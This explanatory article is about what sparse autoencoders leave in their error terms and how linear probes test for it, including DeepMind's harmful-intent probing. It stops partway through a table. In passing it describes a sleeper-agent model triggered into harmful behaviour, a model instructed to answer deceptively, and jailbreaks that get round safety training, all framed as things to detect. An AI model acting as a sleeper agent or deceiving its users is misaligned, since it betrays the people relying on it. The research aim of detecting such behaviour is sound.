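# Task-relevant information in the error terms of sparse autoencoders

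## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out and how a probe can test it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use SAEs to list the concepts that a language model represents. The sum never matches the internal state exactly. The difference, called the error term, may carry information about a concept or behaviour that the learned directions lack. Anyone who looks for a model's hidden knowledge only in those directions would then miss that information.

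In the 1990s, neuroscientists described natural images as sparse sums of basic signals and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the visual cortex, as the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recounts. An SAE applies the same kind of decomposition to the activity of an artificial network.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written x. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts, an attention module that moves information between tokens and a multi-layer perceptron that transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so the activation after a given layer is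 the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

Much of interpretability relies on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If the direction for "French text" is a, then the dot product of the activation x with a measures how strongly the model represents French at that token, and adding a to x should push the model's output towards French. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, because researchers have also found concepts that are represented nonlinearly or in several dimensions.

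Models also seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions that represent those concepts cannot all be perpendicular. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Reading the activation one coordinate at a time therefore doesn't separate the concepts, and researchers have to find the directions.

### The autoencoder and its error

An SAE learns the directions from a large collection of activations, without labels. In the standard form that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) set out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

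f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f, whose entries are called latents. ReLU sets every negative entry to zero, so most entries can be exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds the results to a fixed offset c to produce the reconstruction, x̂. The columns together form the dictionary. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the example of a latent that is active on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

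Training minimises a loss with two competing terms. The first is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' values, which pushes the latents towards zero. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The columns of D must keep length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening its direction to match. Newer designs drop or replace the second term. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes each latent that falls below a learned threshold.

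The error term is what remains:

e = x − x̂

An activation x is exactly the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the error e. People who edit a model through its SAE latents often add e back, so that the edit doesn't change what the dictionary fails to capture. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) do this in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* when they edit the latents of an image-inspection system. They reason that the error may contain evidence of defects absent from the SAE's training images. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split e into a linear error, which a linear map of x can predict, and a nonlinear error, which is the rest.

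Two numbers usually describe an SAE. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared length of the error, divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Real SAEs have substantial errors. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a normalised squared error of 0.21 for a public SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

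*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions of the same data can have equal squared error and equal L0 but preserve different information. In the two-dimensional example used for the proof, one reconstruction gets the first coordinate wrong and the other gets the second wrong by the same amount, so each distorts a readout that the other preserves. Finding out what a particular SAE has dropped therefore requires a test beyond these two measures.

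### Probes and their five possible inputs

The usual test is a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation x by computing a weighted sum of its entries, w·x, and adding a constant, the bias. Training sets the weights w using labelled examples, such as activations from French and English texts. The experimenter then uses the probe to score new examples.

AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two classes. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on a decision threshold or on the bias.

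Probes of this kind can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe one for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe from the difference between the average activations on two sets of contrasting prompts. None of those prompts contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probe detected inputs containing the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99.

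Once an SAE is in place, an experimenter can give a probe five different inputs:

| Input | What the probe sees | What a high AUROC shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation (a dense probe) | x | The activation carries the property in linear form |
| All latents | every entry of f | The latents carry it, perhaps spread over many of them |
| k latents (a k-sparse probe) | k chosen entries of f | A few latents are enough |
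| Reconstruction | x̂ | The property survives the rewriting |
| Error term | e | The SAE left at least a trace of it behind |

Most of the evidence comes from comparing rows. For example, the activation and the reconstruction have the same number of dimensions and get the same kind of probe, so a drop in AUROC from the activation to the reconstruction measures how much linearly readable information the reconstruction loses.

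Comparing the reconstruction with the full set of latents is less straightforward. Because the decoder is linear, for any probe on x̂ there is a probe on f that gives identical scores, so the latents contain at least as much information as the reconstruction. But a probe on the latents has many more weights to fit. The SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used has 16,384 latents, while the Gemma and Llama models that Engels and colleagues studied all have activations of fewer than 5,000 dimensions. If a probe on all latents does worse on new data than a probe on the reconstruction, overfitting is the likely reason. If performance drops when the probe uses only k latents instead of all of them, the information is still in the latents, but no small group of them contains it.

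The remaining comparison, between a dense probe and the latents, has attracted the most argument. Peng and colleagues say that one reason classifiers built on SAEs perform worse than simple ones is that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original activation. They are right about total information, but the lost information may have nothing to do with the particular concept being classified.

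A linear probe can also detect only information that is linearly represented, while the SAE's encoder is nonlinear. Suppose a probe must detect whether an activation has a large component along b in either direction. Half the positive examples contain +b, half contain −b, and the negatives contain neither. A linear probe on x gets an AUROC of 0.5, because half the positives score above the negatives and half score below. Latents can't be negative, so a standard SAE needs one latent for b and another for −b (a redundancy that *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to remove). A probe that adds those two latents together separates the classes perfectly. Latents can therefore beat a dense linear probe in principle, but whether they do in practice has to be tested.

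### Splitting a probe's score

Because x = x̂ + e, the score of any linear probe splits in the same way. Leaving the bias aside,

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

The first part is the sum of w·c and a contribution from each latent, which is the latent's value times the dot product of w with the latent's direction. Tiwari and colleagues use that sum to find the latents a truth probe depends on. They write it as an approximation to the full score, which omits w·e among other terms.

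The average gap between two classes splits in the same way as the score. If French texts score on average 10 points above English ones on the activation, the gap on the reconstruction and the gap on the error add up to 10. AUROC does not split this way because it depends only on the order of the scores. The identity also requires a fixed set of weights, so it need not hold if the experimenter retrains the probe on the reconstruction. Retraining shows what someone could still recover from x̂, whereas keeping the old weights shows what an existing monitor would still detect there.

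A small example shows how little we can learn from the size of the error. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a represents French text and the sign of b represents register. A formal French text gives the activation 10a + b, and an informal one gives 10a − b. The dictionary contains a but not b, and the reconstruction is 9a in both cases. The errors are then a + b and a − b, which have the same size.

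The activation has squared length 100 + 1 = 101 and the error has squared length 1 + 1 = 2, about 2% as much, so the SAE is excellent by that measure. But the two reconstructions are identical, so no classifier could use them to tell formal from informal French. The sign of b can be read only from the error.

Now add English texts, which have no a component. Their activation is b or −b, their reconstruction is zero, and the error is the whole activation. With half the texts in each language, the FVU comes to 1.5/26, or about 6%. A probe for register uses the weights w = b and a probe for French uses w = a:

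| | Activation | Reconstruction | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register: formal against informal | 1 against −1 | 0 against 0 | 1 against −1 |
| AUROC for register | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Language: French against English | 10 against 0 | 9 against 0 | 1 against 0 |
| AUROC for language | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last two rows, a probe on the error detects French perfectly, even though the dictionary has a direction for French and French is clearly present in the reconstruction. The SAE reconstructs the French component as 9 instead of 10, which leaves 1 in the error. Someone who probed only the error would wrongly conclude that the SAE had failed to learn French.

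### Why reconstructions undershoot

Systematic undershooting is called shrinkage, and the penalty in the loss causes it. If the decoder is fixed and a latent's correct value is t, the value f that minimises the loss (t − f)² + λf is t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' example, t and λ are both 1, so the latent's value is 1/2. With λ = 2, a correct value of 10 becomes 9, as in the French case. The same λ would turn a correct value of 1 into 0, so even a dictionary that contained b would leave it in the error.

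Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with γ, the single number that brings the reconstructions as close as possible to the activations when every reconstruction is divided by it. In the toy example γ is 0.9, and dividing the reconstruction by 0.9 gives 10a. This removes French from the error and leaves only b.

Real SAEs are harder to repair. When the same researchers froze an SAE's directions and refitted only the sizes of its latents, the shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap to their better-performing design remained because the directions themselves were poor. This matters for probing because a slightly wrong direction also leaves part of a known concept in the error. Suppose the latent for French points along a direction whose cosine with a is 0.9. The best reconstruction of 10a is then 9 units along that direction. Only 8.1 of those units lie along a, so the other 1.9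 units of a go into the error even without shrinkage.

The penalty affects newer SAEs less. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained an SAE with the penalty and a TopK SAE on a toy model with known concepts, then refitted the sizes of the active latents. Refitting increased the sizes by 22.5% in the SAE with the penalty and decreased them by only 0.05% in the TopK SAE. But Engels and colleagues find that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public suite of JumpReLU SAEs, are still about 10% shorter than the activations.

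That figure is weaker evidence of shrinkage than it looks. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that any imperfect SAE produces reconstructions that are too short on average, even when γ is exactly 1. If an unbiased SAE left 19% of the squared length in its error, its reconstructions would be 10% too short, since 0.9² = 0.81. Tiwari and colleagues report a similar share, 0.21, for one Gemma Scope SAE. Overall shrinkage in these SAEs may therefore be slight. Individual latents can still undershoot, so a probe's result on the error should be compared with its result on the reconstruction.

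### Three separate claims

"The error term contains task-relevant information" can mean three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the error, e. A probe on e that beats chance on new examples supports this claim, provided that the probe has found the right property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows how a probe can find the wrong one. In its synthetic data, a probe for a concept that the representation lacked scored about 50% when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task. Its accuracy rose as the concept became correlated with the task, although the representation still lacked the concept. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels too and see how much of its accuracy remains.

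A stronger claim is that the information is missing from the reconstruction. In the toy example, this is true of register but not of French, although the error contains both. To support the claim, a probe on x̂ or on the latents has to do badly where a dense probe does well. Such a failure is hard to interpret because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a linear probe that finds nothing shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network. In real cases, the loss is also usually partial. A fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.95 means that some of the information is gone but most of it remains.

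No probe can test the third claim, that the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates it with a tiny network that takes three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The network outputs the sum of all three. A probe reads the other two values perfectly, even though they have no effect on the output.

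Something similar happens in large models. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked its latents by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The two top-16 lists shared only two latents. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 latents that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random latents.

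To show that the model uses the information, then, an experimenter has to change the activation and check whether the output changes. The bluntest intervention replaces x with x̂, which deletes the whole error. Studies of circuits do this to "error nodes", which represent the error as one unlabelled component of the computation. The model may use the information even if the output stays the same, because a second copy elsewhere in the network can take over. If the output does change, the cause remains uncertain. In the toy example, deleting the error removes the register and also cuts the strength of French from 10 to 9, and either could be responsible. A cleaner test subtracts only the component along b and leaves the rest of the error, 1a, in place.

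## How much of the error can be predicted from the activation

Two findings from 2024 led researchers to study the error term itself. The error did not seem to shrink towards zero as SAEs grew, and it disturbed a model's predictions more than a random change to the activation of the same length. Later that year, Engels and colleagues found that a linear map of the activation predicts much of the error.

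### The error floor

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4. They wanted a formula linking the error to the number of latents, n, and the number active at once, k. A power law, in which each doubling of n removes the same percentage of the error, fitted substantially better once they added a constant. Their formula for the FVU is

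L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

Widening the SAE shrinks the left-hand term. The right-hand term doesn't contain n, so it acts as a floor. For k = 32 the formula gives:

| Latents | Part that falls with width | Floor | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

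Each doubling of the autoencoder's width cuts the part of the error that shrinks with width by about 11%, so halving that part takes roughly 70 times as many latents. Allowing more active latents only slightly lowers the part that doesn't shrink with width, to 0.18 at k = 128.

Gao and colleagues weren't sure that a floor should exist, but they suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, which is much harder for a dictionary to model. The floor is a constant fitted to the SAEs they trained, not a limit on every possible SAE. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, but it would be useless because its latents would reveal no structure.

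The remaining error makes the model's predictions much worse. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

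### Are the errors unusually harmful?

The interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities far more. Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because they seemed to affect something the model's predictions depended on.

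The dispute that followed was about the random points. Gurnee's random changes favoured no direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that such changes barely affect the model, while random changes with the same mean and covariance as real activations affect it much more.

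Their own comparison was flawed, however, because they moved each activation towards a randomly generated one. This subtracts part of the original activation, which does damage of its own. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by generating two random activations with realistic covariance and moving along the difference between them.

Lee and Heimersheim used about 2 million tokens and first reproduced Gurnee's result with the original random points. The gap mostly closed when they used the new ones. At layer 6, SAE errors and random changes of equal length had nearly the same average effect across SAEs with a range of L0 values. At other layers, SAE errors were sometimes more harmful than the random changes and sometimes less, and they could not explain the variation.

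So SAE errors are probably not pathological, at least in GPT-2 small. They still do about as much damage as an equally large change along the directions in which activations normally vary. This is compatible with the error being ordinary content that the dictionary left out.

### Predicting the error's length and direction

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and discarded the first 200 or so tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and tested the regressions on the rest. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar public suite for Llama.

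One regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + constant

The paper reports that the regression's R², the share of the target's variance it predicts, ranges from 70% to 95% across SAE widths, L0 values, layers and models. The abstract's figure of more than 90% describes only the upper part of that range, and the layer-by-layer results drop lower in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, the activation's length or the model's loss, did considerably worse, except in the earliest layers, where token identity did better than the regression.

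Missing concepts could explain why the length is so predictable. Suppose the dictionary lacks two perpendicular directions, p and q, which have strengths 3 and 2 whenever they are present. The error's squared length is then 9 with p alone, 4 with q alone and 13 with both. The weights a = 3p + 2q produce these numbers. But other explanations are possible. If SAEs reconstructed program code badly, a direction that marks code would predict long errors, whatever those errors contained.

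A second regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix B:

e ≈ Bx + constant

Predicting the error from the activation is harder, with R² ranging from 15% to 72%. R² fell as SAEs became wider and as L0 rose. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces of the activation.

Shrinkage could also make the error predictable, even if the SAE missed no features. If every reconstruction were 10% too short, the error would be 0.1 times the activation x, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as x, with a cosine close to 1. The measured cosine was about 0.5, so the linear map B does more than undo uniform shrinkage. Uneven shrinkage is harder to exclude, because a dictionary that shrinks some latents more than others also produces errors that point in a different direction from x.

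### Linear and nonlinear error

In the second regression, the linear error is Bx and the nonlinear error is e − Bx, the part that a linear map of x cannot predict. An SAE computes its reconstruction from x alone, so the whole error is a function of x, and a sufficiently flexible regression could predict all of it, including the nonlinear error.

A linearly represented concept can therefore produce nonlinear error. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2, and its concept appears in the activation at strength 0, 1 or 4 equally often. The SAE reconstructs 0 and 4 correctly but turns 1 into 0, so the errors are 0, 1 and 0. The best linear fit predicts only 8% of the variance in those errors. The rest is nonlinear error, even though the concept has a direction in the model and the dictionary contains that direction.

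To measure the nonlinear part, the researchers add the linear error back to the reconstruction and compute the FVU of the sum. This nonlinear FVU roughly equals the SAE's ordinary FVU multiplied by 1 − R². At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed about constant as SAEs widened at a fixed L0. The total error shrank, so the nonlinear part made up a larger share of it. For example, an SAE with an FVU of 0.30 and an R² of 50% has a nonlinear FVU of 0.15, as does a wider one with an FVU of 0.20 and an R² of 25%.

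The pattern also held for individual tokens. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error became shorter as SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same length. Wide and narrow SAEs had high error on largely the same tokens.

If the nonlinear part of the error stays constant as SAEs widen, it would explain much of Gao and colleagues' error floor, but not all of it. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, which implies that even very wide SAEs keep some linear error. Both the constant nonlinear part and the fitted curve are extrapolations from two middle layers. At the four other layers where Engels and colleagues varied the width, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as SAEs widened, though Gemma Scope has few SAEs to compare at those layers.

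### Where the nonlinear part might come from

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources. Some concepts are missing from the dictionary. Some of the activation may be dense, meaning that no short sum of directions can capture it. The SAE also introduces inaccuracies when it gets the direction or strength of a learned concept wrong, as in the threshold example. They suspect that the linear error comes mostly from missing concepts and dense content, and the nonlinear error mostly from the inaccuracies the SAE introduces.

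To test this on activations whose components were known, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and fed them back through the same SAE. They hid some latents to imitate absent concepts, added noise to the input to imitate dense content, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of dense content had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise.

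The method failed on a different kind of artificial data, built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. With no noise, the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should have explained a steady share of the variance however many directions were hidden, but the share dipped when an intermediate number were hidden. A linear map apparently can't recover absent concepts cleanly when they overlap with the remaining ones in this way, and whatever it misses counts as nonlinear error. Some nonlinear error in real models could therefore come from absent concepts too.

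An SAE's error may also fall without the SAE learning more of the model's concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. SAEs with 3,200 latents explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary.

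### Do the two parts differ in kind?

If the linear error consists of concepts that the SAE has not yet learned, a new SAE should find concepts more easily in the linear error than in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues chose a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of the 9B model, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, because its linear and nonlinear errors are about equally large. They trained one new SAE on each part for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error reached about 0.59.

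They then checked whether the new latents had recognisable meanings. For 1,000 latents from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation based on the texts that activated the latent most, then used only that explanation to predict whether other texts would activate it. Latents trained on the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one pair of SAEs. The nonlinear error also evidently has structure that an SAE can learn, since an FVU of 0.59 means that a sparse dictionary captured 41% of its variance, and the latents were almost as easy to explain as those from the linear error.

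The researchers repeated the length regression on each part across 329 SAEs. The activation predicted the length of the linear error notably better than that of the nonlinear error, which they take as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned concepts. Some of this gap probably comes from how they constructed the two parts. The linear error is a linear image of x and inherits its structure, and the squared length of x is itself almost perfectly predictable from x. The nonlinear error is what remains after fitting the error with a linear map of x.

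Finally, they measured how much each part of the error matters to the model's predictions. They replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and checked how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error. So the model predicts less well when the nonlinear error is missing.

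### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

An SAE's encoder selects its latents in a single quick step and may select poorly. Gradient pursuit replaces the encoder with a slower search over the same fixed dictionary. For each activation, it greedily adds the directions that best account for the part not yet reconstructed, readjusting the strengths of those already chosen. Engels and colleagues applied it to the layer-20 SAEs, using up to as many latents per token as the encoder had used. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

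The encoder's choice of latents therefore seems to cause little of the nonlinear error, and the dictionary or the restriction to a few directions may cause more of it. Even a larger improvement would have been weak evidence that the encoder had found the right directions. Shi and colleagues report that on artificial data with known concepts, encoders based on a related method, matching pursuit, reconstruct activations well but find the wrong directions, because they reduce the error by using accidental overlaps between concepts.

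The other attempt used SAEs from earlier in the network, trained on the three parts that add up to the residual stream at layer 20: the layer 19 stream, the attention output and the multi-layer perceptron's output. Linear regressions on these SAEs' reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the variance in the whole error.

The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction did much better, predicting 50% of the nonlinear error. The researchers warn that this number may be misleading because the nonlinear error is defined as x − x̂ − Bx, which contains the reconstruction x̂. The weaker predictions may be more useful to people who trace circuits, since they link part of an otherwise unlabelled error node to named latents upstream.

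### A predictable error and a missing concept

None of these regressions tests for a particular concept, and a high R² is not evidence that the error contains a concept the dictionary lacks. If the reconstruction were just the activation shrunk by a constant factor, R² would be 100%, yet every concept would be as readable from the reconstruction as from the error.

A low R² doesn't mean the error lacks a concept, either. In the threshold example, a linear map predicts only 8% of the error, yet the error is 1 whenever the concept is weakly present and 0 otherwise. A linear probe for weak presence would get an AUROC of 1.0 on the error but 0.5 on the activation, where the weak cases lie between the absent and the strong ones. The SAE's threshold makes weak presence linearly readable, so a probe on the error can even beat a dense probe.

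A linear probe on the linear error Bx can't find information that a linear probe on the activation x would miss. A probe with weights w that reads Bx computes w·Bx, which equals (Bᵀw)·x, so it is equivalent to a linear probe on the activation with weights Bᵀw. The linear error can still lose information that a probe on the activation would find.

R² also averages over the whole error, so a concept responsible for a thousandth of the error's variance could be entirely in the linear part or entirely in the nonlinear part without noticeably changing R². Finding it requires a probe for that concept.

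### Later tests and explanations

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) repeated the regressions with SAEs trained only on medical text, about 195,000 examples that were mostly exam questions. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance, and both the length and direction of their errors were less predictable from the activation. This fits the idea that the linear error contains learnable concepts, since an SAE that doesn't have to cover every subject can use more of its latents for medical concepts.

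O'Neill and colleagues' result for the nonlinear error is harder to interpret. They describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report a higher nonlinear FVU than Gemma Scope's. FVU is a share of the activations' variance, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error is larger relative to the activations, not just a larger fraction of a smaller total error. This suggests that specialised training removed linear error but did not reduce nonlinear error. They also found almost no overall shrinkage in either set of SAEs, which makes it less likely that shrinkage explains the linear error.

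The floor may arise because activations lie on curved surfaces. Models can arrange cyclic concepts such as the days of the week in a circle, while an SAE reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, and such sums form flat surfaces. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers have SAEs of more than two widths, which are needed to estimate a floor. Among those six, the layers with higher floors within each model also had more curved activations and a higher intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways to move along the surface.

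Six layers are weak evidence, so they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and dimension they could vary separately. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone predicted 51% of the variation in the error of the widest SAEs, compared with 23% for dimension. Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error.

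Curvature may make the error decline very slowly rather than level off at a true floor. The gap between a curved surface and a flat patch grows with the square of the patch's size, so halving the patch's width cuts the gap to a quarter. But on a ten-dimensional surface, that takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many patches. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the floor would survive at infinite width. They also measured only the total error, so they did not directly test whether curvature could explain the constant nonlinear part.

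Curved surfaces could also slow the decline of the linear error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an SAE can keep reducing its loss by adding latents to common surfaces it already covers, while rare concepts still have no latent of their own. Under some assumptions about how often different concepts occur and how quickly extra latents reduce the loss, an SAE ten times wider would represent far fewer than ten times as many concepts.

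All of these studies measure the error as a share of variance, and one direction can dominate the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost exactly. They fail to explain 33% of the variance in the other directions, which is about 890 times the overall FVU.

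Variance also does not measure how much a direction affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the highest-variance direction at one point in a network, although that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. They also describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors that represent concepts in a model into a component to which the model's output is especially sensitive and a remainder. The sensitive component typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same component of another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

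## Detecting harmful intent from activations, latents and reconstructions

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for one concept, harmful intent, on the activation, the latents and the reconstruction. A linear probe on the activation did better than the probes that used an SAE, and some of the difference remained even when a probe could use all the latents.

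The researchers belonged to an interpretability team that had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so they looked for a practical task on which SAEs ought to help, and chose generalisation. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can learn any cue that happens to separate the training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents can use fewer such cues, so they expected it to perform better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data.

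### The prompts and their hidden cues

The probes classified prompts by whether the user was asking for something harmful. A harmful prompt kept its label even if a jailbreak, a change to the prompt that gets round a model's safety training, stopped the model from refusing. The activations came from the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca. The 3,850 OOD examples came from AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset. The OOD test was harder because it included jailbreak styles held out from training and harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of the text's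 key words.

A prompt has one activation per token, so the researchers also had to decide where to probe. Taking the highest value over all tokens generally worked best, but probing only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. They suspect the model gathers information about harm at that marker.

SAEs helped the researchers clean the data. When they looked for latents that separated HarmBench from Alpaca, one of the best appeared to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harm. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes.

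The cleaning also helped the dense probe, which biases the comparison against SAEs. Smith and colleagues say that without it, the dense probe would presumably have learned the same cues and generalised less well. But they might have found the cues without an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that reading the texts on which a dense probe scores highest can also reveal such cues.

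Cues like these can determine an experiment's result on their own. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. This cue is unlikely to explain the DeepMind results, because the HarmBench prompts that Llorente-Saguer checked had no final punctuation either.

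### Dense probe, single latents and small groups

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the OOD examples, which surprised the researchers. The activation therefore encodes harmful intent linearly, at least for prompts like these.

Llorente-Saguer got similar results with 12 small models from four families. Directions fitted on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.982. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003 in versions of the models that others had edited to stop them refusing, so such probes seem to detect something about the request itself and not just the model's tendency to refuse it.

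Single latents did much worse. Even the best one couldn't fit the training examples, so no latent in the original SAEs matched the datasets' definition of harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues tried k-sparse probes with k from 2 to 50. They chose the latents either by taking those whose average values differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, or by fitting a regression with a penalty that set most weights to zero and then refitting it on the remaining latents without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results. Five latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set.

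These probes were close to perfect on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the OOD prompts, while the dense probe's performance hardly changed. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

### The reconstruction probe

The k-sparse results don't show whether the latents lack some of the information or whether it is just spread across too many of them for a small probe to capture. A probe on the reconstruction avoids this ambiguity because x̂ includes every active latent. It is therefore the study's most informative probe for determining what ends up in the error term.

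Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructions and reported how much these probes differed in performance from the dense probe. They did not state the unit of the differences, but it is probably AUROC, which they used to report the dense probe's performance.

| | Training | Same kind of prompts | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
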